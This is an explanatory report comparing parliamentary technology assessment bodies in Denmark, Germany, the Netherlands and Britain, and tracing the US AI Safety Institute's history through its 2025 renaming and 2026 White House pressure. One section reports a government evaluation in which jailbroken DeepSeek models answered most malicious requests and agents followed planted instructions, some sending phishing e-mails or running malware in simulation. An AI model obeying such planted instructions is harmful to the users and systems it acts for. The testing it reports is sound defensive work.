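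The ministry had no recent outside evaluation of the board to rely on. The board had asked the ministry's research agency for an international evaluation in 2010 and again in 2011, because its legal basis was 15 years old. In its consultation reply, the board proposed carrying out the evaluation in 2012 and covering its expenses in the meantime with the 4.5 million kroner set aside for winding it up. It added that the parties' agreement covered only the grant, so parliament could leave the Act in force and find new money for 2013. Congress had likewise left the US Office of Technology Assessment's Act in force, but this did little to help the Office.

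The parliamentary committee considered the bill at four meetings. Its report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), praised the board's work for its independence, impartiality and fresh thinking, and recommended the bill unchanged. The repeal took effect on 20 June 2012, and the board lost its funding even though no one in power had complained about its findings.

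#### Life as a foundation

By then the parties had agreed that the board's staff could continue their work in a private foundation. In *Aktstykke nr. 65* (2012), the research ministry (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser) asked parliament's finance committee for 0.3 million kroner in capital and up to 3 million more to cover the losses expected in the first two years. The auditor had refused to sign the valuation report without cover for these losses, because he did not think the foundation would otherwise survive the two years.

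The draft statutes gave the minister no seats on the new board. The foundation's council would choose three members, the staff two, and the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA) one. Those six would pick the chair. Formally, the organisation became more independent of politicians than it had ever been, but it lost the money for studies that nobody had commissioned. The board had warned about this and had asked parliament to focus on whether it should remain able to do such studies. Østergaard ruled out a fixed grant on the grounds that the closure was meant to free money for research. He expected the foundation to compete for work on the same terms as anyone else.

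The foundation has managed this, with some bad years. According to companydata.dk, which republishes accounts filed with the Danish Business Authority, its revenue was 10.6 million kroner in 2013. That was almost exactly the size of the old grant, but the foundation now had to win the money. Revenue reached 42.7 million in 2023 and fell to 33.7 million in 2025. Losses in 2024 and 2025 helped shrink its equity from 4.4 million kroner to under 0.9 million. The foundation recently won a public tender for management consultancy.

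The foundation's work has also drifted. It bought another participation organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024. EPTA's *Denmark* page describes an organisation that is concerned with planetary boundaries, the acceleration of technology and democratic renewal, and that often involves members of parliament in its projects. The foundation was once a full member of EPTA but has been only an associate member since 2017.

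A foundation that sells its services can still protect the content of its reports. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* mentions rules that keep projects at arm's length from those who pay for them. But these rules apply only once a client has ordered a study, so they don't ensure that a topic gets studied when no client wants it.

The board had supporters. EPTA wrote to the minister and parliament within days of the deal, and the journal *Nature* published an editorial about the board. Most Danes seem not to have minded. Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, suggests that the lack of active public support may have been an unintended result of the board's success in becoming an established institution. That would be surprising, because the board specialised in involving the public, though the American Office had also lacked visible public support.

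### Germany: a contractor that all the parties share

The German debate began in 1973, when the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed an assessment office for the Bundestag (the federal parliament) after seeing the new American one. It took sixteen years to settle. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* describes the three models under consideration by 1989. The Social Democrats wanted a scientific unit of about 15 people inside parliament. The Greens wanted a foundation headed jointly by members of parliament and outside experts. The governing Christian Democrats and Free Democrats wanted to hire an outside institution and have a parliamentary committee oversee it.

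The coalition used its votes to pass its own model in November 1989. After a tender, the Bundestag signed a three-year trial contract in August 1990 with the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). KIT has run the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, known as TAB, ever since.

This partisan start could have left TAB vulnerable at the next change of government. But when the trial ended in 1993, the Social Democrats joined the two governing parties in the motion that made the arrangement permanent, even though they had lost the argument over the model.

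#### Why put it outside?

The Bundestag had practical reasons for hiring an outsider, such as access to existing expertise and administrative flexibility. *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung*, a chapter of the Bundestag's handbook, adds a political reason, which was to reduce the risk of party influence on the work. A unit inside the administration would have reported to parliamentary officials. According to TAB's *Working method*, the head and staff take no instructions from their employer or the Bundestag when they work for parliament.

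TAB's protection from its employer, KIT, matters because KIT develops energy, transport and information technology, all of which TAB assesses. The first contractor was a nuclear research centre, and nuclear power was one of the most contested technologies in the country. An outside contract distances the body from one set of interests but brings it closer to another, so the ban on instructions has to cover both.

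#### Who chooses the topics

Specialist committees and parliamentary groups propose subjects. The committee responsible for research and technology assessment then decides, in consultation with TAB. A small group of rapporteurs, one from each parliamentary group, does most of the preparation. From 2017 to 2021, it included members from the Left Party, the Greens and the far-right AfD as well as the governing parties. TAB's *The Rapporteurs group TA* describes their role from the decision to begin a project, through the award of contracts to outside experts, to the approval of the final report. They work by consensus throughout.

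This goes well beyond the American minority's right to send requests through the other party's chairman. In Berlin, each group has a say at the start and end of a study. A party that has agreed to the question and accepted the report will find it awkward to call the answer biased. Kai Gehring, the Green who chaired the committee, said that this lets members argue about technology from a common factual basis.

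Consensus gives every group something close to a veto. If one party expects a study to embarrass it, the study may never begin, and nobody outside the discussions will know. The decision to approve a report is more worrying, because the need for agreement from all sides gives the writers a reason to soften passages that might delay it. The staff are free from instructions, but they still know whose agreement they need. It is difficult to say how often this affects the text, since the softening leaves no record.

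#### What renewal does

The contracts to run TAB have mostly lasted five years. In principle, a contractor that must reapply is in a weaker position than an agency head with a fixed term, because the Bundestag could drop the contractor without giving a reason or repealing a law. In 2023 KIT had to beat what its president called strong competitors in an intensive procedure to keep the contract.

In practice, renewal has worked more like a repeated vote of confidence. The committee renewed the contract unanimously in 2013 (TAB 2013), and again in 2018 and 2023. Three different coalitions governed Germany in those years, and TAB kept every parliamentary group's support through each change. This is probably the best evidence that TAB is not identified with one side. The five-year contract also helps a little because it is longer than the Bundestag's four-year term, so each parliament inherits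 a contractor it may not have chosen.

The renewals since 1990 may also mean that the contractor has learned to avoid findings its client would not welcome. The renewals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. The contractor's partners have changed, though. The Fraunhofer Institute for Systems and Innovation Research shared the work from 2003 to 2013, and other institutes then replaced it.

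The committee also reviewed TAB in 2002 and 2010. ITAS, the KIT institute that runs TAB, reports that the second review credited extra effort by the committee for progress in TAB's second decade. ITAS also reports that TAB's aims changed around this time to give more weight to stimulating public debate. Because the committee orders and approves the studies, a favourable review from it suggests that the client is satisfied, but is weaker evidence of independence. Stronger evidence would come from a reviewer with no part in the arrangement.

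TAB remains small. KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023) gives a yearly budget of about €2.6 million, including the partners' share and outside studies, and a team of ten researchers. The current contract ends on 31 August 2028. EPTA lists a German project on the potential and risks of AI agents among its members' new work, so TAB has not obviously become timid in its choice of subjects.

### The Netherlands: a host between the minister and the staff

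The Dutch government founded the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment in 1986. It became the Rathenau Institute in 1994, named after Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who had led an official inquiry into the social effects of microelectronics. The education and science ministry funds it, and the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences houses it. The institute's own board sets the work programme after hearing what parliament, ministries and others would find useful.

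The academy mainly protects the institute from daily interference. The staff work within the academy's organisation, so a minister who disliked a report could not instruct them as civil servants. The minister would have to pressure the academy, an old scientific body that has its own reasons to resist and could make the dispute public.

This protection does not cover the institute's remit or its budget, which the ministry still controls. The remit changed in 2004, under the same host, when the institute took on a second task of studying how the Dutch science system works. This brought it closer to the academy's own affairs, since the academy runs research institutes and speaks for scientists. A study of how the country divides its research money could be more uncomfortable for the academy than for the minister.

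### Britain: from donations to a parliamentary budget

Members of both Houses with an interest in science set up Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) as a charity in 1989. Donations from outside Parliament funded it, so its founders could show what such an office could do before they asked for public money.

Donors who pay for advice to Parliament on science policy often have a stake in that policy. POST was a small office that would need their money again the next year, so it had reason to avoid subjects that would upset them. Even if it never did, opponents could use the list of donors to question its independence.

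Parliament took over POST's funding in April 1993, at first for three years, then extended it, and made POST a permanent office of both Houses in 2001. Members had several chances to let the office lapse and kept it each time. They judged it more on usefulness than on independence, and POST was well suited to that test because its best-known product, a briefing of about four pages, is short enough for a member to read before a debate.

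Members of both Houses sit on POST's board with outside scientists and engineers. Research funders and learned societies still pay for doctoral students to spend a few months there on fellowships. This outside funding is a smaller risk than before, because the office would stay open if a funder withdrew. EPTA lists recent British briefings on digital sovereignty, climate scenarios and the effects of screens and AI on children.

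### What the Danish board lacked

The Danish Act kept members of parliament off the governing body of the Board of Technology, presumably to keep party politics out. Germany and Britain gave them a role: a German rapporteur has helped to choose the studies, and a member on POST's board has some responsibility for the office. When the Danish parties divided the research money in 2011, none of them had a member responsible for looking after the Board. Its governing body consisted largely of nominees from unions, employers and local government, who took no part in the talks.

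The form of funding also mattered. The Danish grant was a separate line that parliament set each year, and negotiators could remove it without affecting anything else. To close TAB, a German committee would have to break its contract or wait for it to run out. POST is part of Parliament's own services, and the Rathenau Institute is attached to an academy. Closing any of these three would involve someone with the standing to object.

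This explanation doesn't fully fit the Dutch institute, which is tied mainly to an academy and a ministry and isn't controlled by members of parliament, as the German body is. If the academy is enough to protect it, then involving politicians cannot be essential. A body may just need one strong institution that would be embarrassed by its closure, and it may matter less which one.

The German rules would not have saved the Danish board either. Cross-party control stops one party from capturing or punishing a body, but in Denmark all the parties agreed. The American Office's evenly divided board had the same limit. If every group in the Bundestag preferred to spend TAB's €2.6 million on something else, the consensus principle would not protect it.

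National habits do not explain the difference very well either, since Germany has also closed such bodies. Baden-Württemberg's state technology assessment academy, the TA-Akademie, closed after eleven years. The preface to its farewell yearbook, *Jahrbuch 2002*, called the academy a successful model and its loss a painful gap.

Four cases are too few to separate these causes. The countries differ in their parliaments, coalitions and budgets, and only one of the four bodies was closed. That closure depended on which savings were under discussion in one negotiation. With a slightly different list, the Danish board might still be a public body, and its statute might look like the reason. The Dutch and British cases are weaker evidence than the other two because the outline of their arrangements does not show how either body behaved when a powerful reader wanted a finding changed. Survival is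 also an imperfect measure of independence. The Danish committee praised the board's independence in the report that recommended closing it, and an office that never annoyed anyone could last for decades.

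## The US AI Safety Institute from its founding to its renaming in 2025

No statute established the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced it in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions, and nineteen months later a new Commerce Secretary changed its name and mission in a press release. Congress funded the institute every year but did not vote on its creation or on these changes. By contrast, ending the Danish Board of Technology required a deal between all the parties in parliament and an act repealing its statute.

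### A new office inside the standards agency

Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023 that gave the Commerce Department many duties. The same week, the department announced the institute, which would help carry them out. In *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), the department said the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers places to test models for new risks and "address known impacts". Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, was in Britain that week for an international summit on AI safety, and her department promised to work with the new British institute.

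The department placed the institute inside NIST, which has worked on measurement and technical standards for more than 120 years. NIST's mission is "to promote U.S. innovation and industrial competitiveness", according to the House Science Committee (2026). Congress had already asked NIST to write the AI Risk Management Framework, a guide to handling the dangers of AI systems. Companies follow it voluntarily, according to another House Science Committee paper. When NIST invited outsiders to work with the new institute, it described itself as "responsible for helping industry understand how to manage the risks inherent in AI products".

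An agency that writes voluntary standards succeeds when companies adopt them. Its staff therefore have reason to consult companies early, avoid surprising them and look for wording that most of them can accept. This approach probably helped the institute get access, since a company that would refuse a regulator might still admit a standards engineer. The approach is less useful when staff have bad news about a product. The institute also inherited NIST's lack of power to fine developers or delay releases.

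Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the institute's first leaders herself. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, from February 2024, named Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. The director had no fixed term set by law and no board to insulate her from the Secretary.

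The next appointment caused a dispute inside NIST. Press reports in March 2024, based on unnamed sources, said that some staff were threatening to resign over plans to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher known for his work on catastrophic risks from AI. They feared that his ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much of the research on such risks, would compromise the agency's impartiality. It is unclear how many people objected. Raimondo made him head of AI safety the following month. Ordinary rules on ties to parties or companies might not cover the influence of a movement and its donors.

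In May 2024 the institute published a strategic vision built on two principles, which the Commerce Department stated as "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and "AI safety depends on science". Kelly was already using the word "innovation" before the next administration added it to the institute's name. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, she said that the institute was there to make sure "we're promoting safe AI innovation".

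### Ten million dollars a year

Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2024 specifically to set up the institute, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the institute received the same amount in each of the next two years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the fiscal 2026 figure as "up to" $10 million, which would let NIST spend less.

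In July 2024 the institute got another $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which a board of government IT leaders distributes to projects across the federal government. The General Services Administration's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justified the award on the grounds that federal agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before deploying them. The agency called the money an investment, but others call it a loan because the fund can ask agencies to pay back what they receive. Press reports put the institute's funding for its first fiscal year at $20 million if they count the award and $10 million if they don't. The higher figure is a poor guide to the yearly budget because the award came on top of the regular appropriation.

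The institute was small. The Office of Technology Assessment had about $22 million in fiscal 1995, before adjusting for inflation, and its analysts did not need to run large AI models. In January 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called NIST "chronically underfunded" in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. It urged Congress to grant the agency's request for an extra $47.7 million for AI research, standards and testing, but the institute's own funding stayed flat.

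The appropriation showed that Congress wanted the institute to exist, which the executive order alone could not show. But Congress had not set the institute's duties in statute, so the Secretary could still rewrite them.

### The consortium

From the start, NIST sought outside organisations to support the institute's work. In a notice in the Federal Register (2023) on 2 November, it invited them to apply to join a consortium. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, the consortium was open to any organisation that could contribute "expertise, products, data, and/or models", and members had to sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST. TechRepublic's *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium* reports that more than 600 organisations showed interest and NIST picked about 200, including Apple, Anthropic, Cisco, Hugging Face and Microsoft.

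VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that consortium members paid $1,000 a year. Two hundred members would bring in $200,000, or 2% of the institute's appropriation, so the fee gave no member much influence over the institute. The institute depended more on contributions in kind, because it needed advanced models and people who understood them, and a few companies had most of both.

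Universities and civil society groups could join too, but membership did not guarantee them influence. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research group that studies the social effects of technology, attended NIST's first workshop for the institute in November 2023. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls asking NIST to consider problems such as bias and discrimination in every working group. NIST did not take up the idea, and it turned the proposed group on society and technology into one on safety and security. This happened under Biden, so some of the narrowing that critics later blamed on the Trump administration had begun before it took office.

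### The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced separate memoranda of understanding with two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the companies would give the institute access to "major new models" before and after their release. The institute and the companies would also do joint research on how to measure the models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks.

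*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memorandums as "non-legally binding agreements", so either company could have stopped sharing models without breaking the law. The institute could only request information, whereas the board of the Office of Technology Assessment could, at least on paper, subpoena a company's documents.

NIST's announcement also did not define "major model", set a minimum time for testing, or guarantee testers access to versions without the usual safeguards. A tester who gets a model three days before release can find obvious problems but has little time to study complicated ones, and the developer has little time to fix them.

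The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements, so the developers and the British testers would learn of at least some findings before the public did. NIST did not promise in the announcement to publish anything or say whether a company could ask for changes to a report.

Letting the developer see results first is reasonable, because a new way around a model's safeguards is dangerous if it becomes public before anyone has fixed it, and the developer may notice a mistake in the testers' setup. But without a written rule, it is hard to tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or arguing for a milder conclusion. During any such argument, the institute's staff would also have known that they needed access to the company's next model.

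The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. Their evaluation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites, appeared in December 2024.

### The change of government

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, which had led to the institute's creation, on his first day back in office in January 2025. The institute kept its appropriation, its place at NIST and its agreements with the companies. At an AI summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", as Oduro recounts. The institute was politically vulnerable because it had "safety" in its name and its director had come from Biden's White House.

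Kelly left that month. Press reports said that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 probationary employees, mostly recent hires with weak job protection. The agency eventually dismissed far fewer. Even a general cut in recent hires could have hurt the institute badly, and more than NIST's older laboratories, because it was only fifteen months old and most of its staff were new.

NIST itself was short of permanent leaders. Slides that NIST (2025) prepared for its advisory committee in June show that the agency's director, chief financial officer, chief counsel and head of standards coordination were all acting officials. An acting official is in a weak position to argue with a Secretary about one small unit's mission.

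### The statement of 3 June 2025

Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The charge was odd because the institute had no power to make companies follow its guidance.

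The list of tasks under the quotation is more informative than the quotation. The table compares that list with the department's 2023 announcement.

| Subject | November 2023 | June 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | Inside NIST | Inside NIST | Kept |
| Model testing | New risks and known impacts of the most advanced models | Capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" | Kept, with a narrower focus |
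| Standards | Safety, security and testing | Security guidelines, and help for industry with voluntary standards | Kept, without "safety" |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No mention | Dropped |
| Outside partners | Academia, industry, government and civil society | Developers and private evaluators, with the centre as industry's main contact in government | Academia and civil society dropped |
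| Other governments | Work with allied institutes | Resistance to "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation of American technology | Replaced |
| Rivals' AI | No mention | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence | Added |

#### Demonstrable risks

Lutnick's examples of demonstrable risks were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Focusing on demonstrable risks is sensible in that testers should base their warnings on something they can show. It could also delay their work, because part of an evaluator's job is to look for dangers that nobody has demonstrated yet. Lutnick introduced his examples with "such as", which left the centre some room to do this.

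All three examples in Lutnick's statement concern threats to the country's security. The statement does not mention bias and discrimination, which Oduro counts among AI's best-documented harms, so evidence cannot have been the only criterion for choosing the examples. The UK institute made a similar choice when it changed its name that February.

#### Industry's main contact

The statement made the centre "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This might well help companies that would otherwise have to deal separately with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. It might also help the testers, who would hear from companies more often.

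NIST had always worked closely with industry, so the task was less of a break than it looks, but industry's standing had changed. In 2023 the department had named industry as one of four groups of partners, and now the centre's purpose was to serve as industry's contact. A week later, NIST's slides for its advisory committee described the new mission only as this role and left out the tests of dangerous capabilities.

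#### Opposition to foreign regulation

The department also told the centre to represent American interests abroad and guard against burdensome foreign regulation. This is probably the hardest task to combine with testing. Suppose the centre's staff found that an American model helps users plan a biological attack. Publishing the finding would give foreign regulators a good reason to restrict the model, and other staff at the centre might then have to argue against the restriction. The testers could still publish, but they would be working against one of the centre's stated aims.

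The founders had wanted American influence abroad too, and Oduro says it would be naive to think otherwise. They planned to gain it by agreeing on methods with allied institutes. An evaluator can serve that aim by publishing good tests.

#### Adversaries' AI

The centre usually relied on developers for access to their models, but its new task of evaluating rival countries' systems depended less on their cooperation. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so American testers can run those models without permission. The centre could therefore criticise DeepSeek without risking its access. The pressure now came from the US government, which had a clear interest in a bad result for China.

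### Testing DeepSeek

Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the centre to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and its first large evaluation of them came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, staff compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks (sets of test tasks), some public and others private, which the centre had built with universities and federal agencies. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, adds that they ran DeepSeek's models from their weights rather than through the company's online service. The DeepSeek results therefore exclude anything the company's servers might add.

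The largest differences were in security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. The testers also planted malicious instructions where AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, would encounter them. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, some sent phishing e-mails or ran malware.

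Other headline figures should be read with more care. The centre found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong reports that on one dataset DeepSeek's V3.1 did this in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The centre also claimed that an American model did similar work and cost 35% less. That model was GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-5, and the figure is an average over 13 benchmarks.

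Lutnick said in the press release that the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". The centre's own scores, republished in December for eight benchmarks, support this for the best American models. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the tasks on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, while DeepSeek V3.1 solved 40%. But gpt-oss, the only American model in the comparison with openly available weights, beat V3.1 on the two cyber benchmarks and did worse on the other six. Someone choosing a free model to run on their own computer would therefore reach a different conclusion from Lutnick's.

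Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped the report would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

#### Was the report fair?

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Eric Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford develops open models, including some without the usual safeguards, and says so in the essay. He objected that outsiders cannot check private benchmarks, that the centre did not test American models for American bias, and that it did not compare DeepSeek with other open models. He also accused the centre of confusing the risk of using DeepSeek's own service, which sends data to China, with the risk of downloading the weights and running them locally, which does not.

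The centre tested another open model, gpt-oss, so Hartford is wrong that it left them out. Its choice of only one is easier to criticise, because a wider range would have shown how much of the security gap is specific to DeepSeek and how much is common to open models. Private benchmarks stop developers from training a model on the test questions, but they also require readers to trust the tester, and a press release with a triumphant quotation from a cabinet member makes that harder.

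Lutnick had specifically told the centre to look for backdoors. Hartford writes that the full report contains no evidence of malicious code in the models, and the centre did not claim in its public summary to have found any. Testers under orders to please the Secretary might have hinted at something worse. The test results look like ordinary, competent work, and most of the political slant seems to be in the framing and the choice of what to compare.

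### A quieter report on Kimi

The centre published its next evaluation of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, on 12 December. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* has a much plainer tone and no quotation from the Secretary. Staff judged the model the most capable from China at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. In their censorship tests, its answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Staff warned readers not to compare these figures with those in the DeepSeek report, because they had since expanded the set of questions.

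Some of the results favoured the Chinese models. On one mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1% and GPT-5 scored 91.8%. The centre called Kimi "a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber tasks. Kimi scored 50.5% on one of the two cyber benchmarks, compared with DeepSeek's 36.7%, and the two models scored the same on the other. "Modest" is a defensible, if slightly grudging, summary of the two results together. In 2026 the centre reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper to use than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks.

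The centre treated American developers differently from Chinese ones. The Action Plan required it to publish its evaluations of Chinese models, whereas Lutnick's statement directed it to assess American systems but did not mention publishing the results. Both of its 2025 reports used American models mainly as a standard that the Chinese models failed to reach. The centre reported how often DeepSeek's agents followed planted instructions, but it published no similar report on the weaknesses of GPT-5.

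### Two readings of the change

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the renaming. Its president, Brad Carson, called it the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and a sign of support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). The group had been lobbying Congress for more money for NIST, so it had a reason to describe the centre as something both parties could back.

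Much of what followed supports him. The centre stayed at NIST with the same budget. NIST reported voluntary agreements with several leading developers to test their models for capabilities that matter to national security. The centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists posts by OpenAI and Anthropic about their work with the renamed centre and the UK institute.

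Oduro read the statement as the end of the government's interest in working with others on AI safety, at home or abroad. She was too pessimistic about work abroad. The international network of institutes continued, and NIST lists a document from it on good practice in measuring AI. By then, the network had also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw the US institute's renaming as a turn from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

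Carson's reading fits the testing better, and Carvao's fits the mission better. People who mainly worry that AI will help build weapons or break into computers lost little in June 2025 and may have gained a more politically secure body, while those who wanted the institute to study discrimination or warn the public about American products lost more. Because the centre's new duties include promoting American AI abroad, it is also harder to know what to conclude when it publishes no warnings about an American model. The model may be safe, or the staff may have decided that a warning would not help with that promotion.

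The Office of Technology Assessment had tried to survive by staying neutral between the parties, whereas the institute survived a change of government because it was given work that the new administration wanted done. That probably protected it better in 2025 than neutrality would have, since Lutnick could present the centre as part of Trump's programme rather than Biden's. But it also tied the centre more closely to one administration's aims, and the next Commerce Secretary can change those aims in the same way.

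## The US institute in 2026: leadership, publication and the White House

Most of the new pressure on the US institute in 2026 came from the White House, although Howard Lutnick, who had rewritten the institute's mission in 2025, was still Commerce Secretary. White House officials reportedly forced out a director, stopped the institute's public reports and brought its senior staff under their own chain of command. They did not need Congress for any of this, because no statute specified who led the institute, what it could publish or whom it answered to.

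Two disputes over Anthropic form the background. In February the Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. That spring, Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws in software. Susie Wiles, then White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent grew increasingly worried that adversaries could use such models to attack banks, government agencies and critical infrastructure, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*.

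### Two directors in three months

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, to lead the centre. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall.

A department official told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that the department had decided to move in a different direction, and thanked Burns for his willingness to serve. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, wrote that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall. In an earlier version of the story, she had written that Burns would leave the centre, implying that he had already started.

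Other reporters describe a dismissal. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from June, Burns was days into the job when the White House abruptly asked him to resign. Some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk, which covers federal technology, cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic.

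Both versions could be partly true, since a new director can hold the post while still filling in forms. The difference matters mainly for future directors. Departments fairly often change their minds about candidates, but if the White House removed a sitting director in his first week because of a former employer, every later director will know that the job offers little protection.

A conflict-of-interest rule could reasonably keep a recent Anthropic employee from running tests on Anthropic's models, but such a rule would cover all developers. The reported objection was to one company, which the administration was fighting. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these reports mentions a complaint about that. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July, although he had been away from the industry for longer than Burns.

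Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. He resigned as CAISI director on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary. This is plausible, because he had been a senior adviser to the deputy commerce secretary (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and so was close at hand when the department needed someone quickly. But the April statement that Mitchell quotes called him "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without suggesting that the appointment was temporary.

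Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, became director of NIST on 30 June and has also been the centre's acting head since Fall left. In July the department expected to announce a permanent director for the centre within weeks. The centre still had none in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

The vacancy may be hard to fill. Many of the people who know how to test the most advanced models learned to do so at the companies that build them, and Burns's removal suggests that having worked for one can suddenly disqualify a candidate. Raman, the acting head, also has a whole standards agency to run, which leaves less time to defend a small unit against the White House. An acting head also has less reason to start a dispute that a permanent successor would inherit.

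### The executive order of 2 June

In May the centre announced its agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on the security of advanced AI, according to the Hindustan Times reprint. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that the Commerce Department removed the text from its website without explanation. Neither article reported that the agreements had ended.

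President Trump signed the order on 2 June. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it requires federal agencies to draw up a voluntary framework for early government access to certain advanced models. Developers who take part can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives it. Agencies may not use the framework to require a licence, a permit or advance clearance for a new model.

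Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered the government a week would still be within the framework. An earlier version of the plan allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until March, persuaded him to put off signing. Sacks argued that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice if companies came to feel they needed government approval before a release. Trump signed weeks later, with the period cut to 30 days as a compromise. The Spokesman-Review also reports that Musk spoke to the president by phone about the order.

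Musk owned one of the three companies in the deleted announcement, so the head of a tested company could speak directly to the president while the government was deciding how testing should work. The Spokesman-Review points out that outside advisers do not face the same conflict-of-interest rules as officials. A strict ethics code for the centre's staff would not have covered these conversations.

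The order also made the centre's role in government less certain. Some officials complained that it assigned a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House national security memorandum published in the same period named security officials in its section on AI threats but did not mention the centre.

### The halt to publication

Soon after Trump signed the order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the halt would apply while the government carried out the order. The centre could still test models and share results with other agencies.

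The White House did not deny this. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, replied that the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" and praised Cairncross for protecting Americans while promoting innovation. She gave no reason for withholding the assessments.

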